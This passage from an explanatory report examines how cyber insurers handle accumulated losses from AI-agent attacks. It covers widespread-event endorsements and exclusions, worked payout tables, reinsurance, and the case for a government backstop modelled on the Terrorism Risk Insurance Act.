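The Taiwan attack belongs in the first of these categories, but Hinton calls only the second systemic. That may understate the danger from attackers, since one group's agents could also reach many companies at once. Dependence on a shared model is also hard to measure. CyberCube points out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but not what for. An insurer could therefore count the clients an outage would affect without knowing whether each would lose a chatbot or its whole ordering system.

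William Altman, CyberCube's director of threat intelligence, said only that accumulation "may rise". Snape's *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reported that specialists thought catastrophic losses directly linked to AI were unlikely in the near term. That article discussed CyberCube's briefing for the first half of 2026, so it probably did not account for ARTEX. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* suggests that actuaries reconsider how often their models assume attacks will happen. It notes that ransomware helped push annual insured cyber losses from $500 million in 2019 to between $4 billion and $6 billion in 2025.

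### How policies limit a widespread event

In 2021 Chubb introduced the best-known wording for this problem, the Widespread Event Endorsement. Sellers's article refers to an earlier Chubb "exclusion", but Chubb (2021) describes a clause that keeps the cover and gives it a separate limit, retention and coinsurance. Coinsurance is the percentage of the loss above the retention that the policyholder pays.

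Under the endorsement, every incident is either a "limited-impact event", which the policy covers on its usual terms, or a widespread event. Chubb lists four kinds of widespread event:

- attacks that enter through trusted software, such as NotPetya
- attacks on severe flaws that only criminals know about
- attacks on severe known flaws that victims have not yet patched
- other events, including large cloud outages and attacks that hackers can carry out "concurrently or automatically" against many victims

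The last of these descriptions fits AI agents well, although Chubb wrote it five years before the Taiwan attack. But Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events* says that a systemic event happens through a single act. If one operator's agents found a separate way into each of 30 companies, Chubb could argue that launching the agents was the single act. A policyholder could reply that these were 30 separate break-ins and that its own loss was a limited-impact event. The wording of the actual policy would decide the matter, since Chubb's brochure is only a summary.

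Westchester (2021), a brochure from a Chubb company, compares the endorsement to flood and earthquake cover in property policies, where a buyer can often choose a separate limit for the rarer disaster. This is reasonably fair because the buyer can see the price of the extra cover and decide whether to pay it, though a company that never reads the endorsement could still find it has much less cover than it expected.

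Some insurers exclude widespread events. Houston Casualty Company's *Widespread Event Exclusion* (2026), an American form dated March, removes almost all cover when related attacks affect 150 other holders of the same insurance and are discovered within 90 days of the first. Attacks are related if they share an attacker, a method, a software flaw or an affected supplier. The exclusion does not apply to attacks that trick the policyholder into taking a further step, as many fraudulent emails do.

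This exclusion does not depend on whether a state was responsible, so an insurer could use it while investigators were still arguing about attribution. But the Houston form defines the shared "method" so loosely that insurers and policyholders could easily disagree about it. If unrelated criminals all used ARTEX, the insurer might say they shared a method. A policyholder could answer that ARTEX is only a tool, and that its agents used stolen passwords at one company and an old software flaw at another.

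A policyholder also cannot tell in advance whether it is covered, because coverage depends on what happens to the insurer's other customers. Unlike the insurer, a victim does not know how many of them have reported attacks.

Jenny Soubra of Verisk said an exclusion was under discussion for losses that one AI model causes at many companies. It would naturally apply to the failure of a widely used model. If insurers wrote it broadly enough to include an attacker's model, it could also remove cover for many of the ARTEX attacks, in which hackers mostly used models from DeepSeek. The insurer would still have to show which model the attackers had used, and Dream has not named the model used in the Taiwan attack.

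### Thirty companies with the same loss

Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI agents exploit the same flaw at 30 companies with the same insurer, and each company loses $6 million. Every policy has a $10 million limit and a $250,000 retention. On ordinary terms, each company receives $5.75 million, and the insurer owes $172.5 million in total.

With a $2 million sublimit for widespread events, each company receives only $2 million and the insurer owes $60 million. The table also shows the effects of a full exclusion and of 20 percent coinsurance, which is applied to the loss above the retention, without a sublimit.

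| Terms for a widespread event | Insurer pays each company | Insurer pays all 30 | The 30 companies bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for any other attack | $5.75 million | $172.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 20 percent coinsurance | $4.6 million | $138 million | $42 million |
| $2 million sublimit | $2 million | $60 million | $120 million |
| Full exclusion | Nothing | Nothing | $180 million |

None of these terms reduces the $180 million loss. The sublimit shifts $112.5 million of it from the insurer to the companies. Some might not survive, since a business that planned for a $250,000 retention would instead have to pay $4 million.

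The Houston form would not apply to this attack, because it requires at least 151 affected customers. If 150 such companies had the same loss, the insurer would owe $862.5 million, but it could owe nothing if the agents hit one more within the 90 days. A sublimit controls accumulation less drastically and gives both sides less reason to dispute whether one more attack was related.

Reinsurers would also share the cost. In a quota share, the most common arrangement in cyber reinsurance, a reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of an insurer's premiums and losses. A reinsurer with a 50% share would pay $86.25 million of the $172.5 million. Reinsurance spreads accumulation but doesn't eliminate it, because the other insurers a reinsurer covers may be facing claims from the same attack.

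Investors carry very little of this risk. A catastrophe bond pays them interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. By mid-July, insurers and reinsurers had completed only one new cyber deal of this kind in 2026, a $35 million transaction by the reinsurer Hannover Re, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*. It covers major cloud outages, so it would not pay out for this attack. Even if it did, the money would cover only about six of the 30 claims.

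### Whether insurers have changed their terms or prices

Caspar Rogers of Assured predicted that insurers would revisit wording like Chubb's. This is plausible because they were already moving toward doing so. Browne Jacobson's *Mythos AI and what it means for insurers*, published in April, said that insurers usually respond to a growing risk of widespread events with higher retentions, stricter security conditions and sublimits.

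George Grimshaw of the broker Clear Group told Garlick in April that some insurers might exclude AI-enabled attacks, and that Lloyd's could require an exclusion across its market, as it did for state-backed attacks. There is no sign yet that Lloyd's has done so. Such an exclusion would be hard to apply, because victims often cannot tell from their logs whether an attacker used AI.

Cyber insurance prices had not reacted by the summer. In Davis's *Cyber insurance holds steady as AI sharpens attack sophistication*, Christopher Keegan said the market had not yet repriced this risk. He expected prices to keep falling modestly for two or three years unless there was a major systemic attack, because new insurers kept entering the market. The interview appears to predate the Taiwan attack, so it is good evidence of conditions in June but does not show that underwriters studied the attack and decided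 to leave prices alone.

Other evidence from before August supports the same conclusion. Gallagher's *2026 Cyber Insurance Market Outlook* forecast that American prices would stay flat in at least the first half of the year, with small increases for health care. Dyson (2026) reported on 7 July that prices had fallen further but were still high enough to cover the risks.

S&P Global Ratings later said that American prices were falling more slowly after more than two years of declines, an early sign that the market was turning. It considered gradual increases most likely, but thought insurers might instead keep competing on price, lose money for several years and then raise premiums sharply. In explaining the change, S&P cited AI as one of several pressures on claims, and its article does not mention Taiwan.

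No published index appears to show what happened to prices at the autumn renewals. A rise would be hard to trace to the July attack, because underwriters were also weighing ARTEX and the breaches in Washington. Most cyber policies run for a year, so many companies would not have seen a new price yet.

### The argument for a public backstop

Jay Sarzen of Conning, the firm whose argument Sellers cited, believes that private insurers "simply cannot absorb" the largest state-sponsored attacks. In an interview before the Taiwan attack, published in Snape's *Why cyber war risks push insurance market toward public-private solution*, he said that a coordinated attack on power, transport or water could cost trillions of dollars, and that a $5 trillion loss would wipe out the insurance industry's capital. Conning estimates the industry's total reserves at about $1.5 trillion.

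That comparison exaggerates what cyber insurers could owe. Insurers told the US Treasury that the limits on their cyber policies totaled $1.9 trillion, so they could not owe $5 trillion on those policies even if every one paid in full. Other kinds of policy might pay for some of the damage, but uninsured businesses and households would bear much of it. Sarzen accepts that insurers already exclude most of the largest potential losses.

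Even a smaller disaster would support his argument. If an attack led to claims for 1 percent of those limits, insurers would owe $19 billion, about twice what Americans paid for cyber insurance in 2024. Insurers would have to use reinsurance and capital to cover what premiums didn't, and some would probably stop selling cyber policies afterwards.

FDD also wants a backstop, but for different losses. It proposes that the government reinsure attacks that cyber policies already cover, but not war or other risks that insurers exclude because they cannot model them. Conning is mainly concerned with the state attacks that many policies exclude. A programme like FDD's might help pay for 300 data thefts by one criminal group, but would do little for the victims of the national catastrophe that Sarzen describes.

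### How the terrorism backstop works

FDD and Conning compare their ideas with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, known as TRIA. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers largely stopped covering terrorism. The Act requires them to offer that cover in most kinds of business property and liability insurance, and in return the government promises to pay part of their losses. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this promise.

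The government pays only if the Treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, certifies the attack as an act of terrorism. The attack must have been violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and it must have caused damage in the United States, with a few exceptions such as damage to American aircraft. The people behind it must have been trying to coerce the American public or government. The secretary cannot certify an attack that caused less than $5 million of insured losses, and can certify one that was part of a war declared by Congress only for workers' compensation coverage.

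Insured losses from certified attacks must then exceed $200 million across the industry in a calendar year before the government pays. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance, and the government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that. A $100 billion annual cap applies to the combined losses of insurers and the government.

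The US government later recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance. For all but the very largest events, it must recover 140 percent of what it paid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). The Act therefore works partly as an emergency loan that insurers receive and businesses across the country repay.

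The programme has cost taxpayers almost nothing, as insurance groups say, but no attack has ever been certified, so this shows little about what it would cost after a major attack.

### Whether the 30 companies would qualify

The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the Act can cover standalone cyber policies, although not those written as professional liability insurance. If the Taiwan attack were repeated against 30 American companies, it would still almost certainly not be certified. A spy who secretly copies personnel records is not trying to coerce the public, and a criminal who demands a ransom is usually coercing a company for money. Theft alone would probably not count as violent or dangerous either.

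Suppose instead that a group used the agents to disable the 30 companies' systems and demanded that Washington change its policy on Taiwan. If the attack endangered people or infrastructure, the Treasury secretary might certify it. But the insurer's $172.5 million in losses would be below the $200 million trigger, so the government would pay nothing unless other insurers lost at least about another $27.5 million.

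If they did, the insurer would still have to pay its deductible, which would be $100 million if its relevant premiums were $500 million in the previous year. The government would reimburse 80 percent of the remaining $72.5 million, or $58 million. If it made no other payments, it would later recover $81.2 million from businesses through the surcharge. With the $2 million sublimit, the insurer would owe only $60 million. That is less than its deductible, so the government would pay nothing, and the victims would bear their losses above the sublimit.

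The backstop may also fail to cover attacks involving a state, because the government reimburses only what insurers owe. If a state caused enough harm to trigger the exclusion in a cyber policy, the insurer might owe nothing, leaving the government no loss to share. In its June report, the Treasury acknowledges that exclusions for catastrophic losses complicate how the programme would apply to cyberattacks. The present backstop may therefore not cover the attacks that Conning considers too big for private insurers.

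### The case against a cyber backstop

The most common objection to a backstop is that it would weaken incentives to invest in security. An insurer that expected the government to pay for the worst events would have less reason to reward clients for patching quickly or avoiding dependence on a single supplier. Those clients would then spend less on security, making a widespread event more likely. Many companies already spend too little, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), even though many breaches exploit weak passwords, unpatched software and other basic flaws.

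The strength of this objection depends on how much insurers improve security now. Pain and Romanosky think insurers do some good, for example by requiring minimum standards before they sell a policy, but could do far more. FDD is more critical. It says insurers mostly rely on what companies report about themselves and rarely hold them to it when a claim arrives. If FDD is right, a backstop would do less harm to security, but the government would be subsidising insurers that do little to prevent losses.

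Good design could reduce the problem. Under FDD's plan, insurers would keep part of every loss and have to share anonymous data about incidents. Sarzen suggested that companies might have to show good security practice to qualify. The June advice from the Five Eyes agencies could supply a basic standard, though somebody would have to check that companies followed it. Contracts can also reward prompt patching. Chubb's policies give clients 45 days to fix a published flaw, after which the client's share of any loss grows in stages. That deadline may be too long if AI agents can exploit a flaw within days.

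A second objection is that private insurers do not yet need help. S&P reports ample reinsurance capacity, and insurers have been cutting prices, which is unusual in a market short of capital. FDD emphasises that American insurers' cyber claims were only about $3 billion in 2023, far below the cost of cybercrime to the economy. Much of that gap comes from companies that never bought a policy. Keegan said it was very difficult to sell cyber insurance to smaller firms because they often do not believe they are vulnerable. A backstop might make policies cheaper, but it would not convince these firms that they are at risk.

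Taxpayers might also end up supporting the programme indefinitely. Congress meant the terrorism backstop to last three years, but after more than two decades the Congressional Research Service finds little sign of a private replacement. Global Relay's *Is state intervention needed for cyber insurance?* raises the question of fairness, noting that the industry has also asked governments to back insurance for pandemics and natural disasters. A government that accepted all these risks could face several huge bills in the same year.

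These objections are strong reasons not to copy the terrorism programme for ordinary cybercrime. They are weaker against a narrow backstop for disasters that no insurer covers, because insurers have little influence over how policyholders protect themselves against events their policies exclude. The government would probably face pressure to help the victims of such a disaster anyway, and it could set fairer conditions beforehand than during the crisis.

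### Proposals in Washington

In May FDD asked the Treasury to recommend a separate cyber programme to Congress in its June report, but the report's main conclusions include no such recommendation. They say only that the terrorism programme can cover certified cyberattacks, and that the wide variety of cyber losses makes this complicated. The Treasury has continued to study the subject and set up a research partnership with the National Science Foundation to improve models of catastrophic cyber risk. In 2022 Congress's auditors had recommended that federal agencies assess whether the risk to critical infrastructure called for a government insurance response.

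Congress has meanwhile voted to extend the old programme, which was due to expire at the end of 2027, until 2034. The Senate passed the bill on 28 September, and the House of Representatives passed it by 379 votes to 23 on 8 December, according to LegiList's *S 4395* (2026). The bill then went to President Trump to sign, according to Hemenway's *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (2026).

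The bill extends the Act without other changes, so it does not create a cyber backstop or relax the test of coercion. An earlier House bill would have raised the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. It would also have given the Treasury 30 days after an attack to announce that it was considering certification, and another 90 days to decide, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. Those deadlines would have helped insurers after an attack by unknown hackers, when they might otherwise wait many months to learn whether the government would share the cost.

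Sarzen still thinks a cyber backstop is likely, but expects politicians to wait for a major attack before they act. The history of TRIA supports him, because Congress passed it only after insurers had largely stopped covering terrorism. In 2026, by contrast, new insurers were still entering the cyber market.
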